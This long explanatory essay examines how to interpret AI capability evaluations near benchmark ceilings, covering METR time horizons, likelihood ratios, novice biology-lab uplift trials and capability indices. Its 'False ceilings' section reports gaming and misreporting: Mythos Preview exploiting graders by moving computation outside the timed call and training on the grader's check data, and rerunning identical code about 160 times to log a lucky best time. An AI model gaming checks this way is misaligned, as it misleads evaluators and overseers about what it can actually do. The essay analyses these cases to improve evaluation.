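About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or otherwise. Leaving them out changed most models' 50 percent horizons by no more than 10 percent, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, in which the agent improves machine learning code as much as possible. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never done. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50 percent to 86–100 percent.

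Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. METR therefore thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. This reading is reasonable, but it narrows what the 12-hour figure means. A model that is very good at optimising code but less good at other long tasks doesn't have a single time horizon, and its average depends on how many optimisation tasks the suite contains.

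#### Errors in the human times

METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that 80 percent of individual times were within about a factor of three of the true length. Averaging over several people reduces the error. The same share of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four, and most of the longest tasks have only an estimate rather than a measured time.

Errors of this size add noise and also inflate the estimated horizons of the strongest models. The tasks labeled as longest are labeled that way partly because someone overestimated their length, just as the highest scorers on an exam tend to have been lucky. If a task that really takes 8 hours is labeled as taking 20, a model that passes it gets credit for a 20-hour task. The effect on weaker models is small because they fail those tasks anyway.

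METR tried two corrections. The first capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated task lengths cannot fully explain the long horizons. The second added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the estimated horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gives the figure of 7 hours and 38 minutes. The method is rough because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR concludes that the true reduction for frontier models could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

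ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, but a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. Ignoring these censored observations makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, enough to cancel much of METR's downward correction. Nobody has yet established which effect is larger for the longest tasks.

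The same reanalysis found that the rate of progress is much more certain than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the people METR timed were all unusually slow or fast, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the time estimates for the harder tasks would be too low compared with those for the easier ones, and real progress would be faster than the trend suggests.

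#### A different model of difficulty

These analyses all measure difficulty by human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI systems, then related that difficulty to human time with a flexible curve called a spline. Their model also gives less weight to repeated attempts, because an AI system's attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. AI systems got the same result on every attempt for 83 percent of tasks, compared with the 60 percent or so expected if attempts were independent.

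On all twelve measures they tried, their method predicted results on unseen task families better than a logistic curve with one shared slope. The improvement came mostly from older systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost the same.

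That agreement is only partly reassuring. The curves that almost coincide all use one slope for every AI system, so they don't help to choose between 12 hours and 8 for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian also tested METR's original method, which gives each system its own slope. The shared slope did better on all but one of the twelve measures, which, like METR's own comparison, supports the lower figure. The curves also agree only within the range of the data, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat from, say, 30 hours to 200, as they found it was between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in capability could move a model's horizon across that whole range. If difficulty rose steeply instead, even large gains would barely move the horizon.

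METR found that its alternative estimates generally stayed inside the published intervals, which it called very wide. This holds for each change made separately. Using only private tasks and also adjusting for errors in task lengths gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, right at the lower limit of 5.3 hours. Every row of the table is below the standard estimate, so 12 hours is better read as towards the high end of the reasonable analyses than as a cautious minimum. ErnestScribbler's result is the main reason not to choose a much lower estimate.

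### What happened when METR added longer tasks

The direct way to check an estimate near the ceiling is to raise the ceiling and test the same model again. METR did this on a small scale in January 2026, when it more than doubled the number of long tasks. These are the models from its comparison, in order of their original horizons:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | Enlarged suite (minutes) | Change |
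|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

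Opus 4.5 had been the closest to the ceiling. Its estimate rose by only 11 percent, while the upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12. The old upper limit had been so high mainly because the suite had too few long tasks that the model might fail. Adding more of them made it much less plausible that the model could do 20-hour tasks half the time.

Six of the seven new estimates fell inside the old intervals. The exception was the later version of GPT-4, which was far below the ceiling. GPT-5's estimate changed far more than Opus 4.5's, although GPT-5 had been further from the ceiling. The choice of tasks therefore affected the estimates at every level, and the ceiling was an additional problem for the strongest models. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that doesn't explain the rise for Opus 4.5, which scored slightly lower with the new software on the old tasks.

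The new suite is only a partly independent check on the old estimates, because 155 of its 228 tasks came from the old suite, 53 of them with changes to the description or the estimated time. A model that did unusually well on the old tasks would tend to do well again. Still, the time-horizon estimates rose for all five of the newer models and fell for both versions of GPT-4, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and advises treating the two suites as measuring slightly different things.

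### Longer tasks and tasks that require judgment

By the autumn of 2026, the January suite was also too easy. On November 20, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which looks at abilities that could help speed up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

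The new suite's tasks are more open-ended and would take people far longer than those in the old one. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The doubling time is reportedly about 3.6 months, close to the roughly four months in the earlier plot. The trend had therefore not slowed when it reached the end of the old suite.

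Models did much worse when the work required judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar task in September 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. That test included a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings and a version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly.

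Models' judgment also improved. Opus 5.5 and other new models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These labels are much coarser than hours, and a handful of expert ratings cannot give a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The gap between the two kinds of task may come from reinforcement learning, which is one way developers improve models. The model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research question to pursue, because a good choice may take months to recognise. The tasks that are easiest to test automatically are therefore also the easiest to train on, so a time horizon based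 on them will tend to overstate what a model can do on other tasks.

METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It compares its tasks to work given to a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. In the week of the November update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

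Longer tasks of the old kind can show how far a model's ability to do well-specified work extends, as they did in November. But a research scientist also has to decide what is worth doing. A model could have a time horizon of several weeks on checkable tasks while its research ideas were still of little use to the people at METR. For a threshold such as replacing a company's research staff, this limitation matters more than whether the correct estimate for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours or 12.

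## How well the hardest tasks separate models below the threshold from models above it

A perfect score is good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold only if models below the threshold rarely get one. The likelihood ratio of a ceiling puts this into a formula:

LR = P(perfect score | θ ≥ T) / P(perfect score | θ < T)

The numerator cannot exceed 1. On most rule-out tests it is already close to 1, because a model above the threshold should find the tasks manageable, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 would increase the ratio by only about 5 percent. The denominator matters much more, since halving it doubles the ratio. With a prior of 15 percent and a numerator of 95 percent, the results are:

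| Chance of a perfect score below the threshold | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 15% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 25% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 40% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 63% |
| 1% | 95 | 94% |

The posterior exceeds 50 percent only when the denominator is below about 17 percent, and nothing in the design of a rule-out test keeps the denominator that low.

### How capable the models below the threshold are

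A model below the threshold could be far below it or just short of it, and its chance of a perfect score is very different in the two cases. The denominator is an average over these possibilities:

P(perfect score | θ < T) = Σ P(perfect score | θ) × P(θ | θ < T)

Take the rung of five 16-hour tasks with a = 1, and suppose that the threshold is 128 hours. The chance of passing all five is 0.1 percent for a model at 8 hours, 3 percent at 16, 21 percent at 32 and 53 percent at 64. Three evaluators agree on these figures and on a prior of 15 percent. They also agree that a model above the threshold is equally likely to be at 128 or 256 hours, which makes the numerator 85 percent. They disagree only about how capable the model is likely to be if it is below the threshold:

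| Expected level, if below the threshold | Denominator | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at 8 or 16 hours (equally likely), 15% at 32, 5% at 64 | 7% | 12 | 68% |
| Equally likely to be 8, 16, 32 or 64 hours | 19% | 4.4 | 44% |
| 20% at 32 hours, 80% at 64 | 47% | 1.8 | 24% |

The same five passes lead to probabilities between 24 and 68 percent, so the likelihood ratio depends on both the test and the models people are likely to run through it. This is why the ratio falls as the field advances.

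The first evaluator's beliefs are odd, though, because they imply a 15 percent chance that the model is at 128 hours or more but only about a 4 percent chance that it is at 64. Evaluators rarely have a good reason to expect a model to skip a level like that. When easy tasks seem to provide strong evidence of a dangerous capability, it is worth checking whether the prior has a similar gap just below the threshold.

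Older models give a rough estimate of the denominator, which is the chance that a model below the threshold passes. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had passed almost all of the marks on Anthropic's research tasks before Mythos Preview did, and Anthropic had judged both to be below the threshold. If Anthropic was right, these results suggest that the denominator for this suite is much nearer to 95 percent than to 10, though two closely related models are a tiny sample.

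### Why much easier tasks are little help

The obvious way to lower the denominator is to use harder tasks. The information in a task, the measure of precision that Warm's method uses, shows how much this helps. For the logistic curve it is:

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of passing at that level. The curve's slope is a·p(1 − p), and the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). The formula is the square of the slope divided by the variance. A steep slope means that a small difference in capability greatly changes the chance of passing, while a high variance means that luck can hide the difference. The maximum is a²/4, at p = ½.

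For a model at a threshold of 128 hours, a 16-hour task with a = 1 provides information of 0.045, compared with 0.25 for a 128-hour task. An evaluator would need five or six 16-hour tasks to learn as much as from one 128-hour task, or about 100 if a = 2. A more discriminating task provides more information about models near its own difficulty but less about models far above it.

The effect on the likelihood ratio is easiest to see with two particular models, one at 64 hours and the other at 256, on either side of the threshold:

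| Length of task (a = 1) | 64-hour model passes | 256-hour model passes | Ratio for one pass | Ratio for five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.75% | 99.97% | 1.002 | 1.01 |
| 16 hours | 88% | 98% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 128 hours | 27% | 73% | 2.7 | 148 |

Five passes on 128-hour tasks would be very strong evidence that a model is above the threshold. However, the 256-hour model would pass all five only 21 percent of the time, so the test would rarely saturate and an evaluator would have to interpret many mixed results.

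In theory, a huge number of easy tasks could also separate models below the threshold from models above it. The 256-hour model would pass 1,000 one-hour tasks in a row 72 percent of the time and the 64-hour model 8 percent of the time, a ratio of 8.5. But this relies on a difference of about 0.2 percentage points per task, which would be hidden by a few faulty tasks or by occasional careless mistakes of the kind METR found in Opus 4.6.

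Anthropic used item response theory to place about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale, and most of the benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level. It gives this shortage of hard benchmarks as a reason for the large uncertainty in the model's score. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same family of methods and reports that many tasks are no longer informative, but a group of harder tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks. An evaluator could therefore drop most of the old questions and lose very little information.

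### Tests of a skill that is necessary but not sufficient

Harder tasks help only if they test the right skills. Suppose a dangerous capability requires two skills and the test measures only one. Let q be the share of below-threshold models that have the tested skill but lack the other. Even if every model with the tested skill passes and every model without it fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/q, because all models above the threshold pass and so does a share q of those below it. If q is 40 percent, the ratio is 2.5, and a perfect score raises a 15 percent prior to 31 percent. Adding more tasks that test the same skill, or harder ones, cannot raise that probability further.

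Evaluators have studied this gap most closely in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, with a focus on working out why experiments fail. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs it, designed the questions to cover know-how that people usually pick up at the bench. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that even virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on questions from their own sub-areas.

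Anthropic used the expert average as its threshold for notable capability. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent and Mythos Preview 57.4 percent. SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52.0 percent, higher than any expert's score. Comparisons with individual experts are somewhat imprecise because many experts answered only some of the questions.

These models still get more than 40 percent of the VCT wrong, so it has not saturated in the usual sense and can still show which of two models knows more virology. But a higher score cannot show whether someone with the model's help could do the laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a newer model, likewise describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

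Anthropic explicitly acknowledged the gap in another test. It worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, to give models a small set of measurements of how well various RNA sequences worked. Each model had two hours to predict how well other sequences would work and to design new ones that would work better. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. It had never published the sequences, so no model could have memorised the answers.

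Mythos Preview's average was above the 90th percentile of human results for prediction and in the top quarter for design. It did not beat the best person at either. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an indicator of whether a model can design novel biological sequences, and designing sequences is only one early step in most of the threats that concern the company. Even a perfect result would therefore not show that a model can design novel sequences or that it has reached the threshold. Anthropic still lists a similar test among the evaluations for a later model, Claude Opus 5.

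Results on a more complete task confirm the gap. On two long automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs to use the model to write a full laboratory protocol for a virus already described in print. Their protocols averaged 4.3 of 18 possible critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Protocols the model wrote alone averaged 4.0 errors. The model therefore passed the tests of separate parts but fell well short on the test that combined them. The groups were small, with 12 people and 5 automated runs, but every protocol had at least two critical errors.

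### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. The best evidence on carrying one out comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest randomized trial so far of AI help in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

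The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials to simulate the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, so there was no sign of a benefit. The AI group did better on the separate steps. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success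 rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, from a rate of about 7 percent to about 12, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

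The trial's null result is fair evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. With the usual 5 percent false positive rate, a trial like this finds no significant effect 95 percent of the time if AI makes no difference, and 64 percent of the time if AI doubles the odds. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, so somebody who considered the two equally likely beforehand should now give the doubling a probability of 40 percent. The probability of a tripling would fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent.

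The study is more important here as evidence about the denominator, the chance that a model below the threshold passes the test. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which, according to METR, had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If the threshold is a large increase in what novices can do in the lab, o3 was probably below it, even though it had easily passed the knowledge test.

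*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices answered difficult biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The AI models often did better by themselves than when a novice used them. A model's high score on questions therefore carries over to people who use it to answer questions, and most of the benefit is lost between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

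### Whether the result applies to newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since the summer of 2025. It is hard for trials to keep up with new models, and according to METR, four frontier models came out while this trial was running. The participants' lack of practice with AI may also have held them back. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. However, participants who used AI more did no better in cell culture than those who used it less.

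In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave a more specific reason to expect better results from newer models. They reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, concentrating on a task that required joining pieces of DNA. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

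In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested other pieces, and many people then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In the new count, 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The 12 people who succeeded are 41 percent of those 29, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

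The second figure may overstate what the others could have done, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the reanalysis is convincing about this task. The AI models had often given bad advice, especially in response to vague questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A better model could therefore remove part of the barrier, but only a new trial can test whether that would change how many novices finish.

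Mak and several other SecureBio scientists also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But only about one in seventeen participants finished all three core tasks, so success at one basic skill is weak evidence that someone can complete the full sequence.

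This doesn't make the older tests more useful for a 2026 model, which will almost certainly score far above the expert average on the VCT whether or not it can give a novice substantial help in the laboratory. In its post on the trial, METR similarly concludes that most biology benchmarks helped to rule out danger while models scored below experts, but are not enough now that models score above them.

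Some newer tests target the missing skills. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them what to do next. The best agents, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. As in METR's judgment tasks, they were weak at deciding what was worth doing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks because many existing benchmarks use images that scientists selected for publication, and these can lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

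Even a perfect measure of laboratory skill would not fully predict actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect.

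### False ceilings

A model can get a perfect score without being able to do the tasks. It may have seen leaked answers, as when GPT-5.2 recalled solutions to SWE-bench problems, or the grading program may have a flaw. Weak models can reach this false ceiling too, which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio and so lowers the ratio.

In two of its research tasks, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview exploiting the grader in ways it had not seen from earlier models. The first task was to speed up the training of a small language model, and the grader timed one call in the program. Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into another function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed call only had to look up the result. The second task was to forecast a series of numbers. Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used to check the forecasts and trained its forecasting model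 on them.

Anthropic's software checks the record of every attempt for cheating, refusals and technical faults. The company excluded all flagged attempts from the final scores, and people reviewed every attempt with a top score. This mattered most for the forecasting task, because if the cheating had gone unnoticed, nobody could have known whether Mythos Preview's improvement was real. Its final error was 4.55, below the mark of 5.3 that Anthropic treats as equivalent to forty hours of human work. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had both missed that mark, with errors of 5.71 and 5.8.

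Leaving out flagged attempts can create a different problem by overstating what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in six of ten attempts and cheats in the other four. Its score is six out of six if the evaluator drops those four attempts, and six out of ten if the evaluator counts them as failures. The second score is more accurate if the model cheated because it could not find an honest solution, but it may have cheated because cheating was quicker. Reporting both scores would show how much the result depends on the evaluator's choice.

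This problem does not arise for a task scored by its best attempt, because one legitimate attempt above the mark is enough. For the language-model training task, Anthropic reports an average, but its human reviewers checked only the top attempts. An exploit that the software missed in an ordinary attempt could therefore have raised the average slightly. The reported speedup was about 52-fold against a mark of fourfold, so a slight increase would not change the conclusion.

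Refusals cause a similar problem in SecureBio's tests. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90 percent of a set of questions about especially dangerous pathogens, and it outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. The questions it answered may have been easier than average, so its higher score does not show greater knowledge.

A model can also inflate a best-of-many score without access to the grader, by repeating a measurement until it gets a lucky result. While using Mythos Preview for ordinary work, Anthropic staff asked it to make a program faster. After it finished improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a typical time of about 7.58. A gain of 1 or 2 percent could not account for a 399-fold speedup like the one on Anthropic's optimisation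 task, but it could push a model over a mark it had just missed.

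## What scores on easier tasks and earlier models add

A perfect score on the hardest tasks is rarely the only evidence an evaluator has. The model has usually attempted easier tasks too, and those results can show how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Earlier models have usually taken the same test, and their results suggest how capable a new model is likely to be before anyone tests it.

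### Results on easier rungs

Suppose that a ladder has three rungs of 20 tasks each, which take people 4, 8 and 16 hours, and that three models attempt them all. The last two columns come from fitting the logistic curve by maximum likelihood:

| Model | 4-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | Discrimination a | Capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | no estimate | no estimate |
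| B | 80% | 85% | 100% | −1.1 | no sensible estimate |
| C | 100% | 85% | 80% | 1.1 | 34 hours |

Model C does worse on longer tasks, as the curve predicts, so its results give both a slope and a level.

Model B passed just as many tasks but did better on the longer ones. Its best-fitting curve therefore rises with task length, which implies that it would fail most tasks shorter than about two hours. If the evaluator rules out rising curves, the best fit is a flat line at 88 percent, which never falls to 50 percent and so gives no finite level. With a = 1, a model that passes 80 percent of four-hour tasks should pass only about 35 percent of 16-hour tasks, and it would almost never pass 20 of them in a row. Task length is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for Model B.

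Luck could explain Model B's results. If all 60 tasks were equally hard for it, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of its seven failures fell among the 16-hour tasks. The tasks it failed may also have been faulty, in which case its true record is the same as Model A's. Or it may have seen the answers to the 16-hour tasks, which would make its perfect score on them weak evidence. These explanations have opposite implications for the model's ability, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right, so somebody has to read the failed attempts and some of the successful ones. If the failures were careless mistakes, the model can do 16-hour tasks but is unreliable on short ones, which matters for a threshold such as replacing research staff. Opus 4.6 showed a mild form of this pattern in METR's tests, where its failures on tasks of a few minutes flattened the fitted curve.

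Model A has the best record, but its results give no information about the slope. Whatever the slope, a high enough capability level makes 60 passes out of 60 almost certain. The slope still determines the lower limit on the model's level (again by the 5 percent standard):

| Assumed discrimination a | Lower limit on Model A's level |
|---|---|
| 4 | 22 hours |
| 2 | 32 hours |
| 1 | 77 hours |
| 0.4 | about 1,500 hours |

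The last slope is roughly the one METR's standard method gave for Opus 4.6. 1,500 hours is about nine months of full-time work. A slope describes how the success rate changes, and Model A's success rate doesn't change anywhere on the ladder.

The evaluator therefore has to take the slope from earlier models that failed some of the tasks. Comparisons of methods by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian both favoured a shared slope, but neither could test whether that slope continues beyond the longest tasks.

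### Forecasting a model's level before testing it

Suppose that four earlier models, released four months apart, had levels of 2, 5, 7 and 16 hours on a test that none of them saturated. A straight line fitted to these levels on a log scale rises by 0.95 doublings per model and reaches about 30 hours for the next model. The four levels lie close to the line, but with so few of them, the 95 percent interval for the next model runs from 9 to 96 hours. Under this forecast, the next model has about a 2 percent chance of reaching a threshold of 128 hours.

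The evaluator knows all this before testing the new model, so the forecast can serve as the prior. The trend then cannot count again as separate evidence. Suppose an evaluator uses a trend to set a prior of 15 percent, and a perfect score with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 raises it to 25 percent. If the evaluator then doubles the odds because progress has been fast lately, the estimate rises to 40 percent, but the extra 15 points come from using the earlier models' scores twice.

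The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is, especially when several organisations rely on the same trend. METR tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", and a little further evidence from Anthropic supported this. Anthropic then described METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion, which also rested partly on a trend. For the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR's evidence included Anthropic-supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran its own tests, so its assessment adds some evidence, but it is not independent of Anthropic's.

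### Ceiling scores in a trend

Treating ceiling scores as exact can make a forecast too low. In the earlier example of five models whose recorded levels were 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16 hours, a line fitted as if the ceiling scores were exact rises at half the true rate. It predicts about 30 hours for the sixth model, whose true level would be 128 hours if the real trend continued. An evaluator with a threshold at 128 hours would expect the model to fall far short of it.

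The error can later make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. If the evaluator replaces the saturated test with a harder one, and the sixth model scores 128 hours on it, the model will seem to have beaten the trend by a factor of four, because the old test was too easy to measure two of the doublings.

Leaving out the models at the ceiling introduces a different bias. Among models with true levels near the ceiling, some will score slightly below it by bad luck, and only those stay in the data. The Tobit model avoids both biases, but with only two scores below the ceiling, its estimate of the slope is very uncertain.

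Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a case in which ceilings hid progress. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because many of the benchmarks in the comparison were almost saturated. Newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, then showed a clear gap.

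Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These estimates depend on knowing each benchmark's real ceiling. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws could be exploited in the way the benchmark requires, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. Epoch AI's results were similar for any cap of 50 percent or more. It also capped CyberGym at 95 percent because some task descriptions were too vague, and it suspects that the true ceiling is lower.

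### How a capabilities index joins many benchmarks

Because any one benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, a long trend has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this curve:

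score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The number α measures how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The formula is the logistic curve from item response theory, applied to a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores at once.

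Scores from models that have taken more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose α = 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 88 percent on the easier and 27 percent on the harder. Its capability must be two units above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and one unit below that of the harder, so the benchmarks are three units apart. If a second model scores 50 percent on the easier benchmark and a third scores 50 percent on the harder, the third is three units more capable than the second, even though they never took the same test.

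The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, and point out that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Because the method uses average scores, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both makes it count about twice as much, without adding new evidence.

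Even so, the index predicted time horizons well, although it had not used those results. Across models in METR's data, it accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, uses the same approach to estimate time horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Such an estimate can replace a missing test result, but it is not evidence independent of the benchmarks in the index.

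#### Why the error bars widen at the top

When α = 1, a one-point difference at a score of 50 percent corresponds to 0.04 units of capability. At 98 percent, it corresponds to about 0.5 units, almost 13 times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore considerably change the capability estimate for a model near a benchmark's ceiling. At the other extreme, most models score close to zero on very hard benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

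Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, adds the company's internal benchmarks and sets the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130. To calculate the error bars, Anthropic repeats the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. Because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, its estimate depended heavily on whether those few were in the sample.

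The AECI scores that Anthropic published for its strongest models between June and September 2026 were:

| Date of the fit | Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 156.19 to 162.84 |
| June | Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 |
| July | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |
| September | Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| September | Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
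| September | Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

All three September intervals extend almost twice as far above the estimate as below it. As with METR's intervals, the benchmarks are better at ruling out lower capability levels than higher ones.

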